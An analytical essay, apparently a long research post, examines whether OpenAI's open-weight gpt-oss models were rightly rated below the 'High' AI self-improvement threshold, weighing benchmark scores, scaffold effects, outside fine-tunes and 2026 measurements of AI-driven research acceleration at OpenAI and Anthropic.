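The judgment on o3 was still probably right. A highly performant mid-career engineer should be able to make most of the changes that colleagues describe and work reliably on jobs longer than an afternoon. o3 was not close to doing either, and it would take a large amount of hidden ability, or many faulty tests, to make up the difference.

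### Do the benchmarks put the models in the right order?

The claim that gpt-oss-120b was no better than o3 depends on benchmarks that rank the closed models in different orders. In April, o3 was five points ahead of o4-mini on the pull request benchmark but six points behind it on PaperBench. o1, which o3 replaced, scored 23% on PaperBench, five points more than o3.

It seems unlikely that o1 was better at research engineering. Its lead of a few points on PaperBench may be due to chance or the choice of scaffold. Either way, a gap that small does not reliably show which of two models would be more useful in a laboratory.

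OpenAI ranked gpt-oss below both closed models on all three tests. Results from outside the self-improvement section mostly agree. On Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates entrants the way chess players are rated, gpt-oss-120b reached 2622 with tools, compared with 2706 for o3 and 2719 for o4-mini. In the hacking tests, which also involve long periods of command-line work, Wallace and colleagues found that o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss, including one they had trained specifically for hacking.

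Tau-Bench Retail, which tests whether a model calls the right functions while handling a shop's customers, is an exception. gpt-oss-120b scored 67.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 65.6% but behind o3's 70.4%. This is a reason to base the argument on o3's rating rather than o4-mini's, because gpt-oss-120b was close enough to o4-mini that it might have come out ahead on a slightly different set of tests.

### Did the models have equal help?

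OpenAI may have tested gpt-oss on SWE-bench Verified with a different scaffold from the one it used for o3 and o4-mini, which could have affected the scores. When o3-mini did badly on pull requests, OpenAI suspected that the causes were poor instruction following and confusion about how to specify tools.

gpt-oss is exposed to the same kind of error because it uses a new message format. OpenAI tells developers that using the format properly is critical to getting the models' best performance. OpenAI designed the format itself, so a crude mistake in its own tests is unlikely, though a scaffold tuned for o3 might still have suited o3 better.

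Wallace and colleagues expected most differences in set-up on the biology and hacking tests to favour gpt-oss, which makes its losses to other models more believable. They made no such claim about self-improvement, but a poor set-up would have to be lowering gpt-oss's scores by a lot to change the argument. gpt-oss-120b would need about seven more points on SWE-bench Verified to match o3, and matching o3 would not mean it had High capability.

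### The verdict on GPT-5

By OpenAI's standard, gpt-oss could have been clearly better than o3 and still have been below High. In the same week as the gpt-oss release, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking, a stronger model than o3, was also below High for self-improvement. So o3 was probably not so close to High that a small error about gpt-oss could have changed the result. OpenAI later said the best score on SWE-bench Verified at about that time was 74.9%. If that was GPT-5's score, as the timing suggests, it was 12.5 points above gpt-oss-120b's.

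GPT-5's rating adds less evidence than an independent assessment would, however, because OpenAI rated both o3 and GPT-5 itself, using some of the same benchmarks and thresholds that it has kept private. If OpenAI set those thresholds too high, or raised them as its models improved, it could have misjudged o3, GPT-5 and gpt-oss together.

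## Whether more training or better tools could have raised the scores

The self-improvement results in the gpt-oss card are for the model as OpenAI released it, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further and give it other tools. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to find out how dangerous it could become in biology and cybersecurity, but did not do the same for self-improvement.

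### OpenAI's two reasons

Wallace and colleagues explained that gpt-oss was not close to High capability in AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI had already trained it on many software engineering and research tasks. They therefore expected that it had little untapped ability and that some extra training was unlikely to add much.

The first reason depends on the second. A model's distance from High only makes a fine-tuning test unnecessary if training can't cover that distance.

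The second reason is plausible. In biology, OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data, so an attacker might add something that OpenAI had left out. Training a model to be better at AI research is much closer to what OpenAI already does to make its models useful to programmers.

Still, skipping the test fits badly with OpenAI's own principle. OpenAI repeats in the gpt-oss card its long-held view that tests of an open model should ideally reflect "the range of ways that downstream actors can modify the model". It adds that testers should cover what a malicious party could feasibly do. That focus on malicious parties works for biology, where the worry is someone who intends harm. But the people most likely to train gpt-oss for AI research are companies and academics doing legal work, who can do it openly and share their methods.

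Some of them also have more money than the attacker OpenAI imagined, who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. METR (2025), whose review covered only biology and cybersecurity, noted that OpenAI had not asked it about actors with more resources, such as a start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result.

Wallace and colleagues found that further training and repeated sampling brought only small gains on other agentic tasks, which is some evidence for OpenAI's position. They acknowledged that their scaffolds were fairly simple and that more elaborate ones might have helped.

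### How much the scaffold matters

OpenAI's best published score for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of small software fixes, is 62.4%. Other testers have got much lower scores from the same model. The maintainers of SWE-bench compare models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives each model a command line and no other tools. They use the same configuration for every model and don't tune it to raise scores. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that gpt-oss-120b solved 26.0% of the tasks in this scaffold and o3 solved 58.4%.

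Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* lists gpt-oss-120b at 37.6% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The best independent result is 60.4%, scored by the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, built the scaffold for that test to match how OpenAI had trained the models.

| Model | Scaffold | Source | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI's own set-up | OpenAI | 62.4% |
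| gpt-oss-120b | Claude Code | Red Hat | 37.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | mini-SWE-agent | *SWE-TRACE* | 26.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's own set-up | OpenAI | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Matched to the model's training | Mavrin | 60.4% |
| o3 | OpenAI's own set-up | OpenAI | 69.1% |
| o3 | mini-SWE-agent | *SWE-TRACE* | 58.4% |

The 23 tasks that OpenAI left out are too few to explain the 26.0%. Low reasoning effort can't be the whole cause, because OpenAI got 47.9% from gpt-oss-120b even at its lowest setting. The minimal scaffold doesn't keep every model's score low either. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had three models above 96% with mini-SWE-agent.

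Mavrin found a better explanation in the logs of the leaderboard run. gpt-oss-120b had tried 860 times to call a tool named apply_patch, which did not exist in that scaffold. OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, has a tool of that name for editing files, and the model had evidently learned to rely on it. To find other such tools, Mavrin prompted the gpt-oss models without defining any tools and recorded which ones they tried to use.

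Supplying these tools changed the model's behaviour a lot. When asked to explore a codebase, it called a directory-listing tool in 29.4% of trials when the tool was undefined and in 98.6% when Mavrin had defined it. OpenAI's guide for developers puts tool definitions in the "developer message", but the model called the tools reliably only after Mavrin moved the definitions to the earlier "system message". An outsider could therefore have followed OpenAI's instructions and still got a poor score.

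The message format probably also contributed. Most software converts harmony, the format OpenAI designed for gpt-oss, to a more common one and back. Mavrin suspects that this conversion distorts the model's output and wrote a scaffold that avoids it. With it, gpt-oss-20b scored 53.3% at medium effort, almost exactly OpenAI's 53.2%.

Mavrin tested only the smaller model. Mavrin also changed the tools and the format together, so their separate effects are unknown. At high effort, attempts that had exceeded the model's text limit were rerun until they reached an answer, which slightly favors the model. But the close match at two effort levels makes OpenAI's 62.4% for the larger model much easier to believe.

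Models often score somewhat higher in their own company's scaffold. o3 scored 10.7 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenAI's scaffold, and Mavrin reports a drop of 11.6 points for Devstral Small 2, an open coding model from Mistral. gpt-oss-120b dropped 36.4 points. Roughly 11 of those points may come from leaving OpenAI's scaffold, and missing tools and the unusual format could account for most of the other 25.

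OpenAI seems to have tested gpt-oss on SWE-bench Verified in a set-up that suited it, so weak elicitation is unlikely to have hidden much of the model's ability there. In the minimal scaffold, o3's lead over gpt-oss-120b would have been 32.4 points instead of 6.7. This is fairly reassuring for the safety verdict, but the reassurance doesn't extend to PaperBench or OpenAI's internal pull requests, where the set-up is less clear.

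The leaderboard gap also casts some doubt on the low CORE-Bench scores in *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*. If neither agent in those runs had the tools the model was trained to use, both scores could be too low.

### Better use of several attempts

Outside reviewers of the gpt-oss testing recommended that OpenAI use "best-of-N" scaffolding, in which a model makes several attempts and the system picks the most promising, in all its evaluations. OpenAI declined because it had already run part of such an experiment elsewhere and expected to gain little from repeating it more widely.

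Results from other open models suggest that gains on software tasks can be larger than that. *SWE-TRACE* describes a coding model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about a quarter as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. The coding model scored 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified in single attempts and 71.2% when a second system guided its choice of actions. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that another open model scored 70.8% when one of its eight attempts was selected. *SWE-TRACE*'s comparison implies that this model scored 61.4% with a single attempt.

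If gpt-oss-120b gained as much as these two models did, between 7.7 and 9.4 points, it would score 70% to 72%, slightly above o3's 69.1%. However, o3 would probably improve with the same help. This help doesn't require changing the weights, so a user could also try it with a hosted model.

### Published fine-tunes

Cosine, a company that sells AI coding agents, trained gpt-oss-120b further for an investment bank that wanted to run a model entirely on its own machines. Cosine's *First look*, published in December 2025, reports that the first round of training raised the model's score by 20% on SWE-bench Pro, the harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. It doesn't give the scores before and after, so the gain could be relative or in percentage points. A model that started at 20%, for example, would end at 24% in the first case and 40% in the second. This ambiguity makes it hard to use the result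 against OpenAI's prediction, but the project does show that a customer had an ordinary commercial reason to pay for this kind of training within months of the release.

The clearest figures come from AfterQuery, a company that sells training data. Spencer M., Michael E. and Carlos G. tested gpt-oss-20b on 89 command-line tasks for agents in *How We Improved Terminal-Bench 2.0 Scores by Over 5x*, using the same scaffold before and after training. The original model solved 3.1% of the tasks on average, or fewer than three. Training on examples of successful work raised this to 13.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 17.0%, or about 15 tasks. None of the training examples came from the benchmark.

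The starting score was probably too low, which weakens the fivefold gain as evidence that OpenAI underestimated how much capability was left to bring out. The tests limited each output to 4,096 tokens, while OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b uses more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning on an average AIME mathematics problem. The scaffold also required the model to give its commands in a format it may not have known well. Some of the gain could come from learning to work under these conditions, and a scaffold like Mavrin's might have achieved that part of the gain without any training.

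But through training the model also learned a better way to work in almost any scaffold. Spencer M. and colleagues found that the original model tended to start writing code based on guesses about the machine, whereas the trained model first listed the files and checked which tools it had.

Fine-tuning has also helped other open models with software tasks. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen-3 32B to 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified, 23.0% above the original model. That is a gain of about 11 points if the figure is relative, and 23 if it is not. But these results partly support OpenAI. The single-attempt scores for the Qwen-based models and *SWE-Master* were between 59% and 64%, about what gpt-oss-120b scored at release. *SWE-Master* describes its starting model as having limited software engineering ability. A large gain from a low starting point is weak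 evidence of what the same training would do for a model that OpenAI had already trained on such tasks.

### Training on a single problem

The result hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's prediction came five months after the release and concerns actual AI engineering. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) kept training gpt-oss-120b while it worked on one problem at a time. A typical run cost about $500.

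One of their problems was to write a fast GPU kernel, a low-level program that carries out a calculation on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. The task came from a public competition, so the researchers could compare the model's work with that of human specialists. It went like this:

1. The model wrote 512 versions of the kernel, starting from a slow one.
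2. A program checked that each version gave correct results and measured how long it took.
3. The researchers updated the model's weights, giving much more credit to the fastest versions than to merely good ones.
4. The model started again from some of the most promising versions, for 50 rounds in all.

On Nvidia's H100 processor, the trained model's best kernel took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The researchers also gave the original model the same total number of attempts, 25,600, without the extra training. Its best kernel took 5,390 microseconds, slower than the fifth-best human entry, so the extra training accounted for the faster kernel on this task.

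On the older A100 processor, the same kernel took less than half as long as the best human entry, although the researchers had timed it only on the H100 during training. In a second kernel competition, the method came close to the best human entry but did not beat it.

OpenAI's statement was about incremental fine-tuning, which aims to make a model better at a whole category of work. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the model on the exact problem they wanted to solve, so their result doesn't directly contradict OpenAI. But it shows that a cheap modification could make gpt-oss-120b much better at some AI engineering tasks than OpenAI's tests of the default model would suggest. Because an open release is permanent, testing before release should also allow for methods that don't exist yet.

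### Would a modified model have been High?

More training and better scaffolds could very likely have raised some of the benchmark scores, but they probably would not have brought gpt-oss to High. That rating requires research impact, which is not the same as a higher score. Even at 72% on SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b would probably have been behind GPT-5, which OpenAI also rated below High.

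The fine-tunes also fall far short of the definition. AfterQuery's model still failed 83% of its command-line tasks. The kernel-writing model beat human specialists, but its method works only when a program can score every attempt, and it took 25,600 attempts to find one good answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues deliberately ignored average quality because they needed only one excellent answer. A research assistant has to do decent work on most of its tasks, including many that a program can't score.

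People still had to choose the problem, write the correctness checks and judge the result. The competition's organisers praised the kernel, but warned that it stored numbers at lower precision, which could cause problems in a full workload. An engineer would have to look into that before using the kernel in a large training run.

The Preparedness Framework defines High by impact, so a model doesn't have to resemble a human colleague to qualify. If researchers could turn a large share of their work into problems with automatic scores, a collection of narrow tools might save them as much time as an engineer would. Two kernel competitions are far too little evidence that anyone could do this with gpt-oss-120b. But OpenAI could have investigated the possibility with a fine-tuning test for self-improvement, and it already had the staff and training software to run one.

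### Who gains from open weights

OpenAI's researchers are an odd group to use for judging a public release, because they already had o3 and other closed models and gained little from the publication of gpt-oss. The definition's 2024 baseline avoids part of this problem, so the definition can still serve as a measure of the model's ability, whoever uses the model.

But the same ability can have different effects depending on who uses it. OpenAI's researchers have a great deal of computing power and many skilled engineers, while a university group may have neither. Such a group would run fewer experiments with an AI assistant, but might gain more from help with code that nobody in the group can write well. Cosine's bank could use gpt-oss on machines with no outside connection. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could retrain it and publish a method that others could repeat, whereas earlier records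 on such problems had relied on closed models.

How much gpt-oss sped up outsiders' research also depends on which other open models they could already use. OpenAI raised a similar question about biology when it asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do. It compared gpt-oss with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI and found that at least one of those models came close on most tests, but it reported no such finding for self-improvement.

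In a later version of their paper, for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the "net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited", still based only on biology and cybersecurity. The equivalent test for self-improvement would compare how quickly research groups outside OpenAI work when they use gpt-oss and when they use the best earlier open model. A model well below the High threshold could still show an effect on that test, because a small gain for thousands of groups might speed up the field more than a large gain at one company.

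## How much research automation the scores measure

The High threshold describes a model that makes OpenAI's researchers more productive. Several steps lie between passing a benchmark and having that effect, and the three benchmarks in the gpt-oss card cover few of them.

### From a passed test to faster research

Take an invented example. Training runs at a laboratory keep losing time, and an engineer deals with it:

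1. Finding the task: the engineer notices that the runs stall whenever they save their progress, and that this costs more than the other problems on the list.
2. Specifying it: the engineer decides that the program should save in the background.
3. Doing the work: the engineer writes the code.
4. Checking the result: the engineer confirms that the saved files are complete and that training still behaves as before.
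5. Integrating it: the engineer merges the change into code that the whole team uses, without breaking anyone's experiments.
6. Relieving the real bottleneck: the team gets its results sooner, provided that nothing else, such as a shortage of processors, was holding it up.

| Step | SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI PRs | PaperBench | MLE-bench (not in the gpt-oss card) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the task | No | No | No | No |
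| Specifying it | Partly: the model has to find the bug's cause | Hardly: the prompt describes the changes | Partly: the model has to infer which results matter | Partly: the goal is fixed, but the model chooses what to try |
| Doing the work | Yes, mostly small fixes | Yes, of unknown size | Yes, including running experiments | Yes, for up to 24 hours |
| Checking the result | Hidden tests do it | Hidden tests do it | Another model does it | A program does it |
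| Integrating it | Partly: tests look for damage to other features | Unclear | No | No |
| Relieving the real bottleneck | No | No | No | No |

In September 2026, OpenAI used a similar breakdown in *Research acceleration*, which sorts the work its researchers give to AI agents into six phases devised by Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The gpt-oss evaluations mostly cover the build phase, though PaperBench also includes some of the run phase.

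Whether a success rate saves a researcher any time depends on the steps around the work. Suppose a job would take the researcher *T* hours, describing it to the model takes *d* hours, and checking the model's work takes *c* hours. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, and the researcher does the job alone whenever it fails, the researcher's expected time is:

*d* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

Delegating a job to a model saves time only if the model's chance of success, multiplied by the time the researcher would need to do the job, is greater than the time spent describing the job and checking the result. For a three-hour job that takes 20 minutes to describe and 30 minutes to check, a 44% success rate, which o3 achieved on OpenAI's pull requests, would save an average of 29 minutes. A rate of 37%, the rough guess for gpt-oss, would save 17. But if half of gpt-oss's apparent successes were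 unusable, as METR found for patches that passed SWE-bench Verified, the researcher would lose 17 minutes. This calculation slightly understates the benefit of delegating because it ignores any useful code in failed attempts, but it shows that the same score can mean a gain or a loss, depending on how many apparent successes are usable.

Time saved on coding may not speed up the research much either. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% of the original time (0.5 + 0.05), so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's pace. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that a strict bottleneck elsewhere would also limit how much more code a laboratory produces, though this is a personal view that some colleagues dispute.

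The interview questions are also much shorter than real research projects. OpenAI discounted o3's interview results because real research takes at least a month, or roughly 160 working hours. A model could answer every hour-long question perfectly without showing how it would handle a project of that length. This matters less for High than for Critical, because High describes an assistant, and a researcher can give an assistant an hour's work at a time.

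### Problems that delayed OpenAI

OpenAI-Proof Q&A is the company's most direct test of bottlenecks. It contains 20 problems that once held up major projects at OpenAI, and its name refers to the more than a day that each one took a team there to solve. Some of the problems influenced the outcome of large training runs or launches. A model might have to explain, for instance, why a system had suddenly become slower.

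OpenAI published results on this test in the GPT-5 system card, two days after the gpt-oss release. The model gpt-5-thinking scored highest, at 2%. The test has 20 problems, so solving one would be worth 5%, and the 2% must be an average over repeated attempts. With three attempts per problem, one success in 60 attempts would round to 2%. The best score as of March 2026, 8.33%, matches five successes in 60.

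The 2% score is weaker evidence than it seems that gpt-5-thinking, and therefore the less capable gpt-oss, could not replace a research engineer, because OpenAI chose problems that its own experts had failed to solve for a day. A good mid-career engineer working alone might also fail most of them, and OpenAI gives no score for individual engineers. The test also leaves out ordinary faults that take an hour to find, and an assistant that reliably found those would save a lot of time.

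By September 2026 something like that was happening. OpenAI's staff reported that agents were very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Attendance was falling at several of the office hours where teams helped researchers with their experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. This suggests that help with easier problems can change how a laboratory works before a model can solve the hardest ones. It doesn't contradict the 8.33%, because the agents had improved since March.

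### Time horizons

METR's time horizons put models and research projects on the same scale, human working time. METR times people on a range of software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes for gpt-5-thinking (95% interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. METR's review of the gpt-oss testing included no such estimate. gpt-oss-120b scored below o3 on nearly every published test, so its time horizon was probably shorter.

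These figures support OpenAI's verdict, but less strongly than they might seem to. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they differ from research in much the same way as other benchmarks. A model also fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon, and an engineer who failed half of all two-hour jobs would need close supervision. However, METR thought that gpt-5-thinking might be close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. It had identified at least seven tasks that the model never solved because of real limits in its ability.

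METR also concluded that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. OpenAI's High threshold is much lower. It is equivalent to giving every researcher one engineer, which roughly doubles the number of people, so a model could be well past High without making researchers ten times as fast.

### Timing developers with and without AI

A more direct method is to time people at work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

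This design covers most of what hidden tests miss. The measured time included the developers' work explaining the job to the AI, reading and fixing its code, and getting that code into a state the project would accept.

Many of them used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Anthropic had reported 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as gpt-oss-120b's 62.4%. So a model with about that score could slow skilled people down, at least in large, mature projects with strict standards. The result may not hold at an AI laboratory, where the staff know the tools unusually well and much of the code only has to work for one experiment. An average over 16 people can also hide large gains by a few of them, which is important because a few people can matter a lot in research.

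METR repeated the experiment with newer tools in late 2025. Developers who had taken part the first time now finished about 18% sooner with AI, although the margin of error ran from 38% sooner to 9% later. By then many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true gain may have been larger. This reluctance also makes such experiments harder to run as the tools improve.

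### What OpenAI measured among its own researchers

In 2026 OpenAI began publishing figures on how AI affects its own research staff, the group that the definition of High refers to. The AI agents in use by then were far stronger than gpt-oss, so the figures can't show what gpt-oss could have done. They are still a useful example of evidence that bears more directly on the threshold than the scores do.

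OpenAI published the latest figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents completed researchers' tasks with no human intervention:

| Tasks | Period | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March 2026 | 23% |
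| Two to four hours of human work | October 2026 | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

News coverage made the last figure sound worse than it is. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agents as failing 75% of such coding tasks, but that 75% would also include tasks that succeeded after a researcher stepped in. In the six months before its September post, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

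These are real jobs that researchers wanted done, including vague ones, so the figures cover specification and checking in a way that SWE-bench Verified does not. But for the September analysis, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, the task lengths were estimates, and OpenAI excluded cases with an uncertain outcome. The figures also depend on which tasks researchers chose to give the agents. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if researchers handed over harder work as the models improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid jobs that agents do badly. OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

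Models appear to do much worse at this work than at benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's internal data with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores, both at an 80% success rate. For matched models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long. Against the strongest models of September 2026, Naam puts the ratio at 133 (26.7 hours on benchmarks and about 12 minutes inside OpenAI). Some of that gap is probably an artefact, because the benchmark figures are extrapolations and researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. Even so, if success on tidy tasks overstated a model's usefulness this much in 2026, there is little reason to think it understated gpt-oss's usefulness in 2025.

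OpenAI also measured activity, and found that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work and its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025. But agents can work for days on things of little value, and OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown. It expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks.

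The figure closest to the definition of High comes from a hypothetical question in the November post. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, each does the work of about 1.67 people. By this crude measure, the agents of late 2026 added about two-thirds as much as one human assistant per researcher would, if assistants and researchers counted equally.

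That number is very uncertain. The researchers were considering a hypothetical trade, and the developers in METR's experiment had misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower. METR (2026) concluded in May that a staff survey by Anthropic provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. But OpenAI at least asked about the right quantity, the value of a model in staff, which none of the benchmarks for gpt-oss can measure.

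### Giving agents a research question

The benchmarks and OpenAI's internal figures show little about how well AI can decide what to investigate. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced in August 2026.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Leading AI agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars of computing and model use, to answer the questions and write their own papers. The answers weren't online, so the agents couldn't have memorised them.

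The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never changed course afterward. When automated reviews identified weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

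Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that their team includes people known for scepticism about rapid self-improvement. Different software around the model might have kept it working for longer.

If the finding holds, it concerns Critical more than High, since an assistant doesn't have to choose the research question.

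### Measuring the pace of progress itself

METR took another approach at Anthropic, examining whether the company's models were improving faster than before. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, it interviewed about 15 employees and had access to data on computing, staffing and unreleased models.

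METR's main measure was an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate was that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, across different methods of analysis, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

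A measurement like this covers every step of research, so if AI writes more code but another bottleneck cancels the benefit, the pace of progress doesn't change. It also covers work that outsiders never see. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump followed by progress at the usual rate, but the unreleased models made that explanation hard to maintain.

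The approach still relies on an index of benchmark scores, so it mainly shows progress on well-specified tasks. Separating AI's contribution from everything else that changed at Anthropic is partly guesswork. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

How does a faster pace relate to an assistant for every researcher? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a rough conversion. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument runs as follows:

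1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × compute).
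3. With the same computing power, algorithmic progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
4. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed now may be about ten times the old amount.

Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own gain at about 12 times. If Cotra is even roughly right, AI was contributing far more to Anthropic's research by late 2026 than one engineer per researcher would.

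The same assumptions give a rough idea of what a model exactly at High would do. If one assistant per researcher doubles the available labour, algorithms would improve √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Cotra's 2.5 to 3 implies that algorithms account for between half and two-thirds of overall progress, so overall progress would be only about 1.2 or 1.3 times as fast as before. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied by more than that depending on the method. A laboratory could therefore reach High without a clear change in its overall pace, so measurements of pace are probably better suited to detecting Critical.

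### Who decides that a model is High?

Critics object that nobody can measure OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds properly and that OpenAI judges its own models against them. For High, OpenAI doesn't specify how to measure its researchers' output or compare it with 2024. For Critical, it doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months count as "several". If "several" means six, at five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would have made two and a half years' worth of progress by the time a model met this criterion.

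OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a favourable answer. METR spent three weeks evaluating gpt-5-thinking, but no outside group evaluated gpt-oss for self-improvement. Critics have since noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, named outside testers for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

Timing makes the problem worse. METR warned in its GPT-5 work that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act would already have passed, because those risks come from a company's internal use of a model and from theft of its weights. An AI that speeds up OpenAI's research would also do this before its release.

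The best reply is that a threshold has to describe what people worry about, even if that is hard to measure. OpenAI could have defined High as a score on SWE-bench Verified, but that definition would have been useless within a year. Other tests are becoming less useful too. The full title of a November paper from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". A definition based on research output doesn't become outdated in this way. The evidence from 2026 also shows that a laboratory can estimate its own gains, if only roughly.

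This is a fair answer to the complaint about measurement, but it doesn't address self-certification. Anthropic's experience is more helpful there. It set a numerical threshold, which is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The number didn't remove the need for judgment, but it gave an outsider with access to the data something definite to disagree about, which nobody had for gpt-oss.

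OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. In September it wrote that AI companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement, and in November it again proposed that they publish indicators.

### Do low scores prove more than high ones?

A research engineer needs many skills, and each benchmark tests one or two of them. Passing a benchmark therefore shows little about a model's other skills, but failing one may be enough to show that the model can't do the job. OpenAI reasoned this way when it rated o3 below High.

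The asymmetry between bad and good results depends on a capable model being very likely to do well. Suppose a model with High impact has a 5% chance of doing badly on a test, and a model below High has a 60% chance. A bad result then divides the odds that the model is High by 12, while a good result multiplies them by only 95/40, or about 2.4. If the test is unfair, or the testers give the model poor tools, a High model might do badly 40% of the time and a weaker one 75% of the time. A bad result would then divide the odds by only about 1.9.

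Among the gpt-oss evaluations, that condition holds best for OpenAI's pull requests, where a score of around 37%, if that was the score, would be quite damaging. It holds less well for PaperBench, which was hard even for the PhD students. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss didn't clearly do badly in the first place.

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 had no plausible chance of reaching High for self-improvement, but in the same chapter it called its evaluations a lower bound on the model's capabilities. To rule out High, OpenAI therefore also needs a reason to believe that its tests missed little, and it needs a stronger one if outsiders can retrain the model.

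The High threshold depends on impact, so a model could fail a whole class of engineering work and still meet it. OpenAI's agents in 2026 were poor at writing code for serving models, yet the median researcher would have given up a large part of the team to keep them. Technical help and monitoring runs were among the uses that grew notably at OpenAI in 2026, but none of the three gpt-oss evaluations tested either.

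Counting work that nobody tested probably would not have made gpt-oss High. OpenAI's staff had better models throughout the second half of 2025, yet at the start of 2026 the median researcher by agent use still used coding agents only modestly, according to OpenAI's September post. People can be slow to adopt a useful tool, but OpenAI's researchers would probably not have neglected one as useful to each of them as a mid-career engineer.
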